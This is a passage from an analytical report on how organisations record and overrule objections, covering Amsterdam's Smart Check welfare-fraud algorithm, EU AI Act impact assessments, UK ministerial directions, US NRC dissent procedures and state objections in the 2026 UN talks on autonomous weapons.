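| Comments | A higher cut-off reduces flags from 12,000 to 9,000 a month, which allows 16 minutes each. I am keeping the variable because without it the model missed a third of the hidden income in the trial. Seasonal workers will be paid during reviews. I will drop the variable if more than 20 per cent of 200 reinvestigated flags on them are wrong by 31 August. | We have noted the concerns. The benefits outweigh the risks, and a human makes the final decision. |
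| Residual risks approved by | Head of the office. Medium, because payments continue. | Project board. Medium. |
| Consultation responses reviewed by | Head of the office. The panel wants random checks. In the trial, 97 of 100 random checks fell on honest claimants, against about 10 of 100 flags. | We considered all responses. |

An auditor can conclude from the adequate version that the head of the office understood the advice, accepted part of it and had a reason for rejecting the rest. She can also check whether the reason was true, using the logs to see how long reviewers spend on each flag and payment records to see whether seasonal workers were paid. If the true error rate is still 15 per cent, the error rate in a sample of 200 will exceed the 20 per cent limit only about one time in fifty, so a result above the limit would be a good reason to act. If the office is still using the variable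 in September after such a result, the head will have broken a written commitment.

An adequate reason may still be a bad one. If most seasonal workers belong to one ethnic group, keeping the variable may be unlawful discrimination, no matter how much hidden income it helps find. The head can accept a risk on the office's behalf but not a breach of the law, so if the officer advises that the model is unlawful, the head can overrule that advice only with a legal argument.

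The empty version shows little more than that the office asked for advice, as Article 35 requires. It doesn't identify who made the decision or which concerns they rejected. The statement that a human makes the final decision doesn't address the officer's point that this human lacks the time. The auditor can't conclude that the launch was a mistake, but she should report that the office gave no reasons for overruling the advice. She should also ask the officer for her original wording, since someone else may have written the vague summary, and check the "medium" rating, because a "high" one would have required the office to consult the regulator. Offices can prevent vague summaries by having the officer write her own.

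### Article 27 of the AI Act

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires another document, the fundamental rights impact assessment. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, public bodies and private providers of public services must complete one before they first use most of the listed high-risk systems. The same duty covers organisations that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The duty now applies to benefits systems from December 2027.

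The assessment must describe:

- how the office will use the system, for how long and how often;
- which groups the system is likely to affect, and how it might harm them;
- how people will oversee it;
- what the office will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

The office then notifies the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act, of the results.

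The article has no specific provision for dissent. It doesn't require the office to ask a data protection officer for advice, consult the people affected or explain why it rejected an objection. The Act's preamble suggests involving affected groups, independent experts and civil society, but only where appropriate. The authority receives the results but doesn't have to approve them before launch. A complaints procedure can help a claimant the system has harmed, but it comes too late for an objection to the design.

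A benefits office can record objections in the DPIA, which it needs anyway. Article 27 lets the new assessment complement the DPIA, so the office can keep both in one file with the officer's advice and the reply. The Commission could also add a line for objections to its template for the new assessment. In a November 2025 document published by the Council of the EU, it listed the guidelines containing that template as still in preparation.

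### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, the data protection officer approved a welfare-fraud model, but representatives of welfare recipients objected to it. The fullest account is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), by journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

The city began designing Smart Check in 2019. At the time, a caseworker read each welfare application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, reduce the number of investigations and increase the share that found errors. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

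Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the model was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of algorithm designed to let staff see what produced a score. It used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and sent anyone who scored above 0.56 for further investigation. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of those cases were labelled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only around 7 per cent of people.

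When the model flagged an application, one employee checked whether the flag was justified, a second investigated and a third made the final decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Dutch public Algorithm Register. The city also planned training and work instructions to counter automation bias.

### What the Participation Council advised

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project. In a table like the ICO's, the officer's line would read "accepted", and the dissent would appear only in the line about consultation.

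The advice came from the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefits recipients, advocates and other representatives that advised the city. City staff presented the model in late 2021. After two more meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". *Slimme Check* (Openresearch.amsterdam, 2024) gives the council's three grounds. The table compares the advice with what the city did.

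| The council's advice | What the city did |
|---|---|
| Stop the project | Went ahead with a pilot |
| Variables such as year of birth discriminate | Removed age and other variables |
| Processing everyone's data to find a few irregularities is disproportionate | Took more care to show responsible use of data, but still scored every application |
| The city uses algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control | Entered the model in the public register in spring 2023, but told city councillors about the pilot only in the month it was due to start |

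The council thus helped improve a project that it wanted the city to abandon. *Openresearch.amsterdam* describes the changes to the model but no written reply to the council's demand to stop the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, later told the journalists that there was "too much emotion" in the group for it ever to support the idea. His remark may explain why the talks failed, but it doesn't address the council's objection that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

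The city did defend the model's proportionality publicly, saying in the register that a more accurate model would lead to fewer unnecessary investigations. It measured the burden by the number of people it would investigate, while the council counted everyone whose data the model would process. The city could have added that caseworkers already read every application, so a score intruded little further. The council could have replied that predicting someone's honesty from other people's past cases is more intrusive than checking a form. A written answer in 2022 would have put that argument on file before the pilot.

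### Testing the model for bias

In 2022 the city ran its first model on applications from the previous year, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |

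Multiplying the first two rows gives the third. For non-Dutch applicants, 53.04 per cent × 33.33 per cent is 17.68 per cent. Flags on non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be right than flags on Dutch applicants, but the model flagged non-Dutch applicants so much more often that they were still about 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

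The city chose to equalise the third row because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It then reweighted the training data. Among the cases worth investigating, it reduced the weight of cases involving people with non-Western nationalities and increased the weight of those involving people with Western nationalities. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. This removed most of the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and the model became less fair to parents.

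Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected to the premise that reweighting could make the model fair. In a letter to officials, he warned that the model might treat people with a migration background fairly overall and still discriminate against women in that group. Testing more combinations of characteristics would help, but bias is harder to detect in smaller groups because they contain fewer cases.

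The caseworkers were also biased, and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's analysis. This bias was the strongest argument for trying the model, since stopping the project would leave it in place.

### The pilot and the decision to stop

The city piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications between April and August 2023, though accounts differ on the exact months. *Lighthouse Reports* found that women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations mostly went up, while the share that found something barely changed.

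*Openresearch.amsterdam* reports more favourably on effectiveness, saying that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account seems more reliable on effectiveness because Lighthouse Reports published the underlying figures, although these came from the city, which ran the tests and returned only totals. Lighthouse also says that the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city had no caseworker decisions from the same months to compare it with. According to the Pulitzer Center account, however, a human reviewed the same applications.

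The disagreement about bias may be smaller than it looks. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the men. If the rate for women was 22 per cent higher, the model wrongly flagged 18.3 per cent of them. Chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about one time in thirteen. Such a result is a warning but doesn't prove that the model was biased against women, and it certainly doesn't allow the city to call the model fair.

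The excess flagging was probably easier to fix. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low because the training data contained far more cases worth investigating than the real applications did. The team wanted perhaps another 12 months to refine the model. In early November, de Zwart formally recommended stopping, arguing that the model risked automating unequal treatment and that the city hadn't shown it was necessary or useful enough to justify that risk.

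In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot. The city couldn't be certain of preventing unintended discrimination, which it had made a condition of continuing. City councillors agreed with the decision in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

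The Participation Council got the outcome it had asked for 20 months earlier, but this doesn't show that the city had accepted all of the council's advice. The alderman's reason overlapped with the council's concern about discrimination, but it didn't settle whether the city may score every applicant to find a small number of errors. The same question could therefore come up again if a model had better test results.

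The Participation Council won't be there to raise it, because the city repealed the ordinance that had established the council (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The repeal was proposed on 12 December 2023, a few weeks after the alderman stopped the pilot, but the timing doesn't show that the two decisions were connected. Welfare applications went back to the caseworkers, and the city has postponed a promised report on their biases several times.

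## Recording and overruling objections by officials and technical staff

People who build or run a system often learn of its faults before outsiders do, but to object they would have to contradict their own managers. Two public procedures let them object formally. In the UK, the official in charge of a department's money can ask a minister to put a disputed spending decision in writing. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, most employees can object to a technical decision and get a written answer.

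The NRC has separate directives for objections to drafts, called non-concurrences (NRC, 2020), and objections to positions it has already adopted, called differing professional opinions (NRC, 2023). American documents shorten "differing professional opinion" to DPO, an abbreviation also used for the data protection officer whose advice goes into an impact assessment.

| Question | UK written direction | NRC non-concurrence | NRC differing professional opinion |
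|---|---|---|---|
| Who may object? | The department's accounting officer | Employees who write, contribute to, review or sign off the draft | Most employees, and contractors |
| On what grounds? | Regularity, propriety, value for money, feasibility | Disagreement with the draft, but not personnel disputes or misconduct | Disagreement with an established technical, legal or policy position |
| In what form? | A written request to the minister | A form with reasons and alternatives | A form with reasons, likely consequences and alternatives |
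| Does work stop? | Only until the minister gives the order | Normally the draft stays unsigned until the review ends | No general halt |
| Who decides? | The minister | The manager above the person who signs | The head of the responsible office, with an appeal to the top |
| Are the reasons public? | Usually | If the objector asks and managers agree | If the objector asks and managers agree |
| What protects the objector? | The minister takes responsibility | Managers should not blame her for delays | A ban on reprisals, and several ways to complain |

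### How a minister overrules an accounting officer

The accounting officer is normally the permanent secretary, the civil servant who runs the department and answers directly to Parliament for its spending. According to the Institute for Government, a think tank, the accounting officer must ask for a direction if a minister's decision fails any of four tests: regularity, propriety, value for money and feasibility. Spending is regular if the department has legal and parliamentary authority for it, and proper if it meets the standards of conduct for public funds. A plan is feasible if it can work as intended.

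A permanent secretary has a duty to ask for a ministerial direction when a proposal fails a test, so objecting is part of her job. Northern Ireland has a similar procedure. *Ministerial Directions*, from its Department of Finance, describes the "acid test" as whether the officer could justify the activity if asked to defend it.

Ministers and officials argue before they exchange formal letters. Peter Riddell, then head of the Institute for Government, told Civil Service World that the permanent secretary first raises her concerns and "a long period of vigorous argument" follows. Treasury officials also take part. Civil servants then draft both the request for a direction and the direction itself, according to *Ministerial Directions*, a page of examples for civil servants. The letters formally record the argument after it has ended, so they may show little about what either side conceded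 earlier. If the minister backs down during the argument, no direction is issued or counted.

According to the UK government's own collection, also called *Ministerial Directions*, directions have been presumed public since 2011 unless they must stay confidential. The rule as summarised there requires an order from the minister but doesn't mention reasons. The accounting officer informs the auditors. If a direction is confidential, she also shows it to the chairs of the Committee of Public Accounts and the parliamentary committee that follows her department. She has to explain why it is secret and when she expects to publish it, according to a Treasury answer of November 2024 in Parallel Parliament's *Ministerial Powers*.

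People outside government cannot check how often ministers issue confidential directions, so any public count of directions is a minimum. Parallel Parliament's *Ministerial Powers* (2026) records that when an MP asked whether ministers had issued any confidential directions since July 2024, the Treasury replied that it does not publish that information.

Ministers issued seven directions in 2018, five in 2019 and 19 in 2020, according to Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds*. The government's collection has a heading for every year from 2018 to 2026 but none for 2017, which suggests that it published at least one direction in each year that has a heading. Permanent secretaries or acting permanent secretaries requested 38 of the 41 directions that the Treasury counted in an earlier answer, which Parallel Parliament reproduces.

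The pandemic caused most of the jump in directions in 2020. In June alone the government published six in which the business secretary, Alok Sharma, overrode officials' doubts about whether support schemes for businesses would give value for money. Other directions let the work and health departments exceed their spending limits. In cases like those, the official may well have agreed with the minister and needed a direction only because the rules didn't otherwise allow the spending, so a high number of directions in a year doesn't necessarily mean that officials and ministers seriously disagreed.

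The case of Hatfield Colliery, a Yorkshire coal mine threatened with closure, shows how the procedure works in an ordinary year. In early 2015, officials at the business department asked the business secretary, Vince Cable, for a direction about a payment to the mine, and he authorised the payment. Either paying or refusing could have looked political, because Cable belonged to the governing coalition, an election was a few months away, and the mine was in the constituency of the leader of the opposition, Ed Miliband. The direction allowed officials to make the payment and made Cable answerable for it, but it did not establish whether the payment was a good use of public money.

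### Objecting to an NRC draft

Before the NRC issues a document, the staff concerned sign to show that they agree with it. An employee who disagrees is expected to talk to her colleagues and managers first. If that fails, and if she wrote, contributed to or was due to review or sign the draft, she can register a non-concurrence. The NRC procedure then runs as follows:

1. She tells her supervisor and the person who will sign the document. She normally has five business days to fill in a form with her reasons, the possible effect on the agency's work and her alternatives. She ticks a box if she wants a written evaluation.
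2. A programme manager checks that she is eligible and may try to settle the matter informally. Her supervisor reads the form and can add comments, or join the objection.
3. A coordinator agrees a summary of the issues with her and writes an evaluation, including reasons if the agency decides to change nothing.
4. The draft goes back to everyone on the sign-off list with the objection attached. Colleagues who had already agreed may withdraw their agreement.
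5. The manager above the signer approves the evaluation, and the signer can then issue the document.

In rare cases the signer may issue the document earlier, after coordinating with the director of the NRC's Office of Enforcement, which runs the programme. The 2020 directive sets no deadline for the whole review. The schedule follows the document's due date, though managers should move that date if they need more time.

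The fourth step is probably the most useful for anyone copying the procedure. A colleague who signed because the calculations in her own field were right may have missed an error in a calculation elsewhere, and the objection gives her a chance to look again before the document goes out.

An employee who disagrees but doesn't want a dispute can instead ask the NRC to take her off the sign-off list. The official copy then has no space for her signature, and the NRC doesn't treat her removal as a non-concurrence. Her supervisor has to tell the signer about the disagreement, but the document won't show later readers that she was ever on the list.

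### Objecting to an established NRC position

After the agency issues the document, an employee can still file a differing professional opinion, even if she has already lost a non-concurrence on the same point. She describes the agency's position, her own view and what she expects to happen if the agency doesn't adopt her view. She also rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low.

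A panel, normally of three people, examines the objection. The objector can nominate candidates, and one of them should normally be on the panel. The chair should come from a different office and cannot be either of her two closest superiors. As far as possible, the agency also leaves out anyone who helped form the disputed position. Panel members should ignore the objector's qualifications and possible motives. She and the panel agree on a summary of the issues, which prevents the panel from answering a weaker objection than the one she made.

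The panel only makes recommendations. The decision normally rests with the director of the office where the disputed document originated, so directors may be judging their own office's work. The director must explain the decision in enough detail for an independent reader to follow it. An employee, but not a contractor, can appeal to the NRC's executive director for operations, or to the commissioners if the employee's office reports to them.

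Under the 2023 directive, the NRC aimed to decide an objection within 135 business days. That allowed 10 for screening, 10 for attempting a quick settlement, 10 for choosing the panel, 75 for its report and 30 for the decision. An employee then had 15 business days to appeal, and the agency aimed to answer within another 77. Someone who used every stage could wait 227 business days, or about 45 weeks, even if nobody missed a target.

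The directive does not generally suspend the disputed position during that time, though senior managers must act on an objection that seems to involve an immediate danger to the public. The objector must still do her assigned work. When the case closes, the agency files the objection, the panel's report and the decision together, and keeps them for 30 years. It lists closed cases on an internal website, including those it doesn't release to the public.

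### The faster timetable of 2026

In March 2026 the NRC revised both routes for staff dissent. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), it now aims to finish a non-concurrence in 11 to 15 business days, compared with 59 in the past, and a differing professional opinion in 11 to 21. A presidential order and the ADVANCE Act had pushed the agency towards faster licensing. Under the act, a dissent should affect decisions and schedules only in proportion to its safety significance.

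Pressure for changes had also come from outside government. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) came out of a workshop that June, where former commissioners, senior leaders and staff spent part of the time discussing how to improve the dissent procedures.

Staff now rank each objection by safety significance and spend more effort on the serious ones. Reviewers work on nothing else until they finish. They also check whether the agency has dealt with the issue before, though the 2023 directive already excluded repeat objections without significant new information. Mike King, the executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that the changes will not make reviews less thorough. Two trial runs took 7.5 business days on average.

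Both trials were non-concurrences, so they provide little evidence about the other route, where the whole process now has less than a third of the time the panel alone used to get. Much of the old delay may have been waiting, since panel members did the work on top of their normal jobs, and removing that waiting would not reduce quality. I worry more about the ranking than an objector with a simple case would about the deadline, because some objections are about how serious a problem is. If an employee thinks the agency has underestimated a danger, people who share the agency's estimate could rank her objection low.

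### An official with too little time per case

Suppose an analyst in the hypothetical benefits office calculates that, with 12,000 flags a month, reviewers have 12 minutes to review each one but need 16.

Under the UK procedure, the analyst can't ask for a direction. She has to persuade the accounting officer to do so, perhaps through several layers of managers. Her best ground is feasibility, since the plan relies on reviews that the staff don't have the hours to do. Value for money would also be relevant if rushed reviews led to many pointless investigations. If the law required meaningful review, her objection might concern regularity, as a legal objection to Australia's Robodebt scheme could have. If the accounting officer agreed with her and the minister insisted, the public would probably see the letters. If the accounting officer thought 12 minutes was enough, this procedure would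 not record her calculations.

The NRC's procedure would suit her better. If she were on the sign-off list for the launch document, she could write down the two figures and propose a higher cut-off that produced only 9,000 flags. The launch would normally wait until a manager had approved a reply. A reviewer who wasn't on the list would need a manager's permission to use the procedure, although she might know more than anyone about how long a case takes.

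If she noticed the problem after launch, she could file a differing professional opinion, but the software would keep running. It would produce about 75,000 more flags over 135 business days, compared with about 12,000 over 21. A quick answer therefore helps claimants if the system is already in use, but if the launch is waiting for that answer, it mainly helps whoever wants to launch. An office that copies the American procedure could reasonably set a short deadline for live systems and a longer one for drafts.

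Twenty-one business days would be enough for this objection, since a panel could time a few dozen reviews in a week. They might not be enough for a claim that the score is unfair to seasonal workers, which could require the panel to reinvestigate hundreds of cases.

### Few people object

NRC staff use the two formal objection routes about ten times a year or less, according to Nuclear News, although the agency makes thousands of decisions. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2020) covered about 2,800 employees. If the workforce is still roughly that size, at most about one employee in 280 objects formally in a year.

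King attributes the low number to the vast majority of decisions not needing the procedure. That could be true, because the NRC wants staff to settle disagreements by talking, and no form is filed when they do. But the number would also be low if employees were afraid to file. There would be about ten objections a year if 11 disagreements remained unsettled and 90 per cent of the employees concerned filed, or if 67 remained unsettled and only 15 per cent filed.

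The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* reports surveys in which only 15 per cent of NRC staff said they would be willing to raise a safety concern through a differing professional opinion, and 53 per cent said their co-workers would not use non-concurrence. The second figure measures what staff expect of their colleagues, so it is better evidence of the procedure's reputation than of how many would use it.

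British directions are rare too, and only a few people can request one. Their rarity may add to their force, since a minister who receives a request knows that a senior official is prepared to disagree with him in public.

### Whether objectors suffer for it

The best evidence on careers comes from surveys of NRC staff, most of it reported by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that criticises the agency. In Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, the group gives these results from a 2015 survey:

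| Statement | Share of staff |
|---|---|
| The NRC has a climate in which truth can go up the chain of command without fear of reprisal | 64% |
| I can raise any concern without fear of retaliation | 68% |
| It is safe to speak up in the NRC | 77% |
| I heard of someone in the last year who met a negative reaction after raising a differing view | 20% |

The survey is probably the one that the NRC Office of the Inspector General commissioned at the end of that year, the *2015 NRC Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2016). Its response rate of 70 per cent is good, although people who feared reprisals may have been less willing to answer.

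Most staff thought it was safe to speak up, and several people who reported hearing of a bad reaction may have heard about the same case. Still, a safety regulator has reason to worry if about a third of its staff do not agree that they can raise any concern without fear. In an older survey described in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #194*, nearly a fifth expected bad consequences from using the differing professional opinion procedure.

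It is harder to establish what happened to employees who did use the NRC's process for raising differing views. In a 2016 survey of these employees, every respondent reported being excluded from work activities and passed over for advancement, according to Utility Dive, but the Union of Concerned Scientists itself pointed out that the responses could have come from a single person. The group's author wrote that more than one objector had privately told him of negative consequences. The NRC told Utility Dive that it strongly believes in letting staff share differing views without fear.

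The NRC's formal protections for objectors are fairly extensive. Employees may prepare their case during working hours, and managers must make sure that objecting doesn't count against them in performance reviews. Employees who suffer reprisals can complain to the inspector general, among others. An employee can also keep her name from most colleagues by having a manager submit a differing professional opinion for her, though the agency can't promise that her identity will stay secret.

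In a letter to Congress, the NRC's chairman, Ho K. Nieh, reported no confirmed violations of the whistleblower-protection standards for supervisors in the 2025 performance cycle. This is weak evidence that no objector suffered, because an employee who misses a promotion may never find out why, and her case would count as confirmed only if she complained and won. The staff surveys predate the current directives and the 2026 timetable. A new survey that asked recent objectors about their assignments and promotions, and compared them with similar colleagues, would be more useful than the letter or the existing surveys.

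### Whether the record protects the wrong person

A recorded overruling can also protect the official who objected. Riddell told Civil Service World that a permanent secretary wants the minister's order as "protection" for when she appears before a parliamentary committee. That is fair, because she shouldn't take the blame for a decision she advised against. But she must still carry out the decision, as must an NRC engineer whose objection fails. In the benefits office, claimants could still get 12-minute reviews even though the analyst had a clear conscience and the minister had a signed letter.

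A direction protects the minister less than it seems to, because it makes it harder for him to claim later that nobody warned him, and publication lets opponents quote the warning against him. He may not care much if he has a safe majority or expects to have moved to another job by the time the harm appears. A confidential direction carries even less political risk for him, since outside government only the auditors and two committee chairs may know of it at first.

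When NRC staff send a document to the commissioners, they must enclose the form for any non-concurrence on it, or the case file for any associated differing professional opinion. This rule is useful because commissioners can't later claim that staff hid the disagreement from them, though they could still miss it because the covering document need not mention it.

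## Recording and overruling objections by states

A minister can overrule an accounting officer, but no one ranks above a state in treaty talks. The effect of a state's objection depends on how the meeting takes decisions. A single formal objection blocks the text under consensus, but under majority voting the text can still pass, with the objection on the record.

### What a state can do with an objection

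A state that dislikes a text can respond in four ways, though not all of them are available in every forum.

| Response | What happens to the text | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Block consensus | The meeting does not adopt it | Nobody takes on a new commitment, and existing law continues to apply |
| Join consensus with a statement on the record | The meeting adopts it | The wording stays the same, but the statement is evidence of how that state reads it |
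| Vote against and explain the vote | It passes if enough others support it | A UN General Assembly resolution of this kind is only a recommendation, and the explanation shows that the state rejects any rule it implies |
| Enter a reservation when joining a treaty | The treaty stands | The reservation excludes or changes a provision between that state and those that accept the reservation |

States can make reservations only to treaties. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a reservation unless the treaty in question forbids it or the reservation contradicts that treaty's object and purpose. When the United States joined the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons in 2009, it reserved the right to use such weapons against military targets among civilians if it judged that they would do less harm than the alternatives. Several European states objected that the reservation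 defeated the protocol's purpose.

A statement on the record can matter long after the meeting because customary law develops from what states do and accept as law. A state that objects openly while a customary rule is forming, and keeps objecting, can generally avoid being bound by it. One statement is unlikely to be enough, but a state that stayed silent would find it harder to claim later that it had never agreed.

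A state that blocks a text stops only one body from adopting it, and the other states can still write the same rules elsewhere. Even if the CCW's parties adopted a protocol on autonomous weapons, it would bind only the states that chose to join it. An opponent can therefore refuse consent when the conference considers the protocol and, if it is adopted, refuse to ratify it.

### What states put on record in September 2026

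Shortly before the expert group adopted its elements by consensus on 4 September 2026, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, recorded that paragraph 25 is based on what a system can do. He also recorded that the group had considered but not adopted proposals to base it on purpose or primary function instead.

In den Bosch's mention of the rival proposals is useful to later readers. If a government argues in 2028 that the paragraph covers only weapons designed mainly to attack autonomously, others can answer that the group was offered this reading and did not adopt it. Lawyers use a treaty's drafting history this way when the wording is ambiguous, and negotiators will probably do the same with the elements, although the elements are not a treaty. But In den Bosch did not name the states behind the rival proposals, and the record gives no reasons for overruling them.

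Türkiye then put its position on record. According to a United Nations transcript, it had meant to speak after the group adopted the report but had to do so beforehand. It denied that references to control and human judgement set a new legal standard, and said it was ready to join consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new obligations. It called certain qualifiers in the report's recommendations "essential" to its agreement. It said that the group's work should not lead to a legally binding instrument or form the basis for one, and that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. The chair agreed to include the statement in the record and publish it on the convention's website.

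Türkiye obtained much of what a veto could have given it, without being blamed for a failed session. If another government later cites the elements against a Turkish weapon, Türkiye can point to its statement, and the other government can reply that the statement was only Türkiye's reading. No delegation contradicted the statement in that session, but silence late on the last day is weak evidence of agreement. The other states got a text that Türkiye accepted, though its acceptance is worth less to anyone who hoped the text would change the law. If most parties attached conditions like these, the text could be read in dozens of different ways.

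These details come from the UN's unofficial, machine-made transcripts, and errors in them can affect the meaning. In the transcript, Türkiye rejects "a legally binding instrument or laws", as if it opposed law in general. It almost certainly said "on LAWS", short for lethal autonomous weapons systems. The UN also warns that it made the transcript from a recording that has since been cut from 3 hours 14 minutes to 9 minutes, so parts may not match the audio. The written version of the statement is the safer source for anyone who needs to rely on it.

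Many objections are not recorded as statements and show only as missing text. In March 2026, a Pakistani delegate recalled that at his first session, in 2023, delegates sat until one or two in the morning and were asked what they could live with. They "ended up deleting almost everything from the report" (United Nations, 2026). At the same meeting in 2026, Belgium warned against another "deleting through consensus spree". It wanted the report to preserve the group's collective work without requiring every delegation to endorse every word.

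The September report kept much more than the 2023 report, although Austria and others lost paragraphs they wanted. One way to apply Belgium's idea would be to leave a disputed paragraph in the report and list underneath it the states that reject it. Readers would then know what most of the group had supported and who had objected. The objectors would have little reason to agree to this, because under consensus they can have the paragraph removed without being named beside it.

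### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The elements left open what kind of instrument they might become and whether states would negotiate one. The Review Conference in Geneva had to decide both questions in November.

Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. They wanted 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft by the end of them (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Peru's ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the committee dealing with the subject, then proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with the draft due in 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

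At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia had already called the CCW the best possible platform for the issue and said that discussing it in other forums would be counterproductive, according to the United Nations transcript. But it wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussions. Austria answered that another mandate merely to deliberate would not resolve any of the issues the group had left open.

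On 16 November, the first day of the conference, Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society organisations, take part in the debate. This prevented the conference from adopting an agenda, The Straits Times reports in *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, so states spent much of the week in closed informal talks. According to the Turkish news outlet Anews, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, regretted that procedural disagreements had also kept states from reviewing how the convention is being implemented.

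*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the best account of the changes to the mandate. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns on international law and whose founder criticised the outcome, so his judgement of who was to blame needs more caution than his account of the order of the drafts.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
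|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The main parts in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that was presumed to be a protocol, then the same without the presumption |
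| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Diplomats put square brackets around words they have not agreed on. By Saturday morning, supporters of a treaty had given up the protocol, its binding force and the reference to prohibitions, and Russia still objected to the word "negotiate".

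The mandate agreed on 21 November asks the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. The group can also recommend the instrument's legal status, such as a binding protocol. The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said that states would decide at the end whether the text would be binding, non-binding or a mixture, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*. Since that decision also requires consensus, a state can help draft the text for two years and then block it from becoming binding.

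It is less clear how much was lost by leaving out the word "negotiate". Nakamitsu said at the closing press conference that the work would require intensive negotiations, even though this isn't stated in the mandate. Comparison with earlier mandates is also more hopeful. The draft mandate at the previous review conference, in 2021, was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. The 2023 mandate, as quoted by United Nations (2025), was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The task has thus moved from measures to elements and now to an instrument. This is progress, but it took five years, and none of the three mandates commits anyone to binding rules.

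### Who objected

Because the decisive talks took place behind closed doors, outsiders cannot check which state rejected which word. Thöni told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. But according to Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, an anonymous diplomat told the news agency AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. In the same report, Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, insisted that "nobody's innocent", suggesting that other countries were behind Russia.

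Accounts of the American role also differ. Løvold describes the United States and Russia as weakening the text together. According to Antena 3's Romanian article *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, diplomats quoted by the Guardian said that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks while American delegates looked for a way to reach consensus. These accounts are compatible if the United States wanted a weak mandate and Russia was reluctant to accept any mandate. The Romanian article also counts European and NATO states among those willing to have a new protocol, but then lists Britain, France and Germany among the opponents of a new binding law.

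A state that blocks consensus in an informal session doesn't have to write down its reasons or propose an alternative, as an engineer at the US nuclear regulator must when she objects to a draft. The head of Russia's delegation reportedly said that they had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. Other delegations can't argue with a lack of instructions, and nobody can test it afterwards as they could test a claim that a restriction would weaken a state's military.

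States can also lose the chance to explain themselves in public when a meeting is shortened. The CCW's annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will.

### Votes in the General Assembly

The opponents can't stop a text on their own in the UN General Assembly. On 29 October 2026, its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member, voted on a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations" on an instrument. The committee approved a similar resolution in November 2025.

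| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | States that voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
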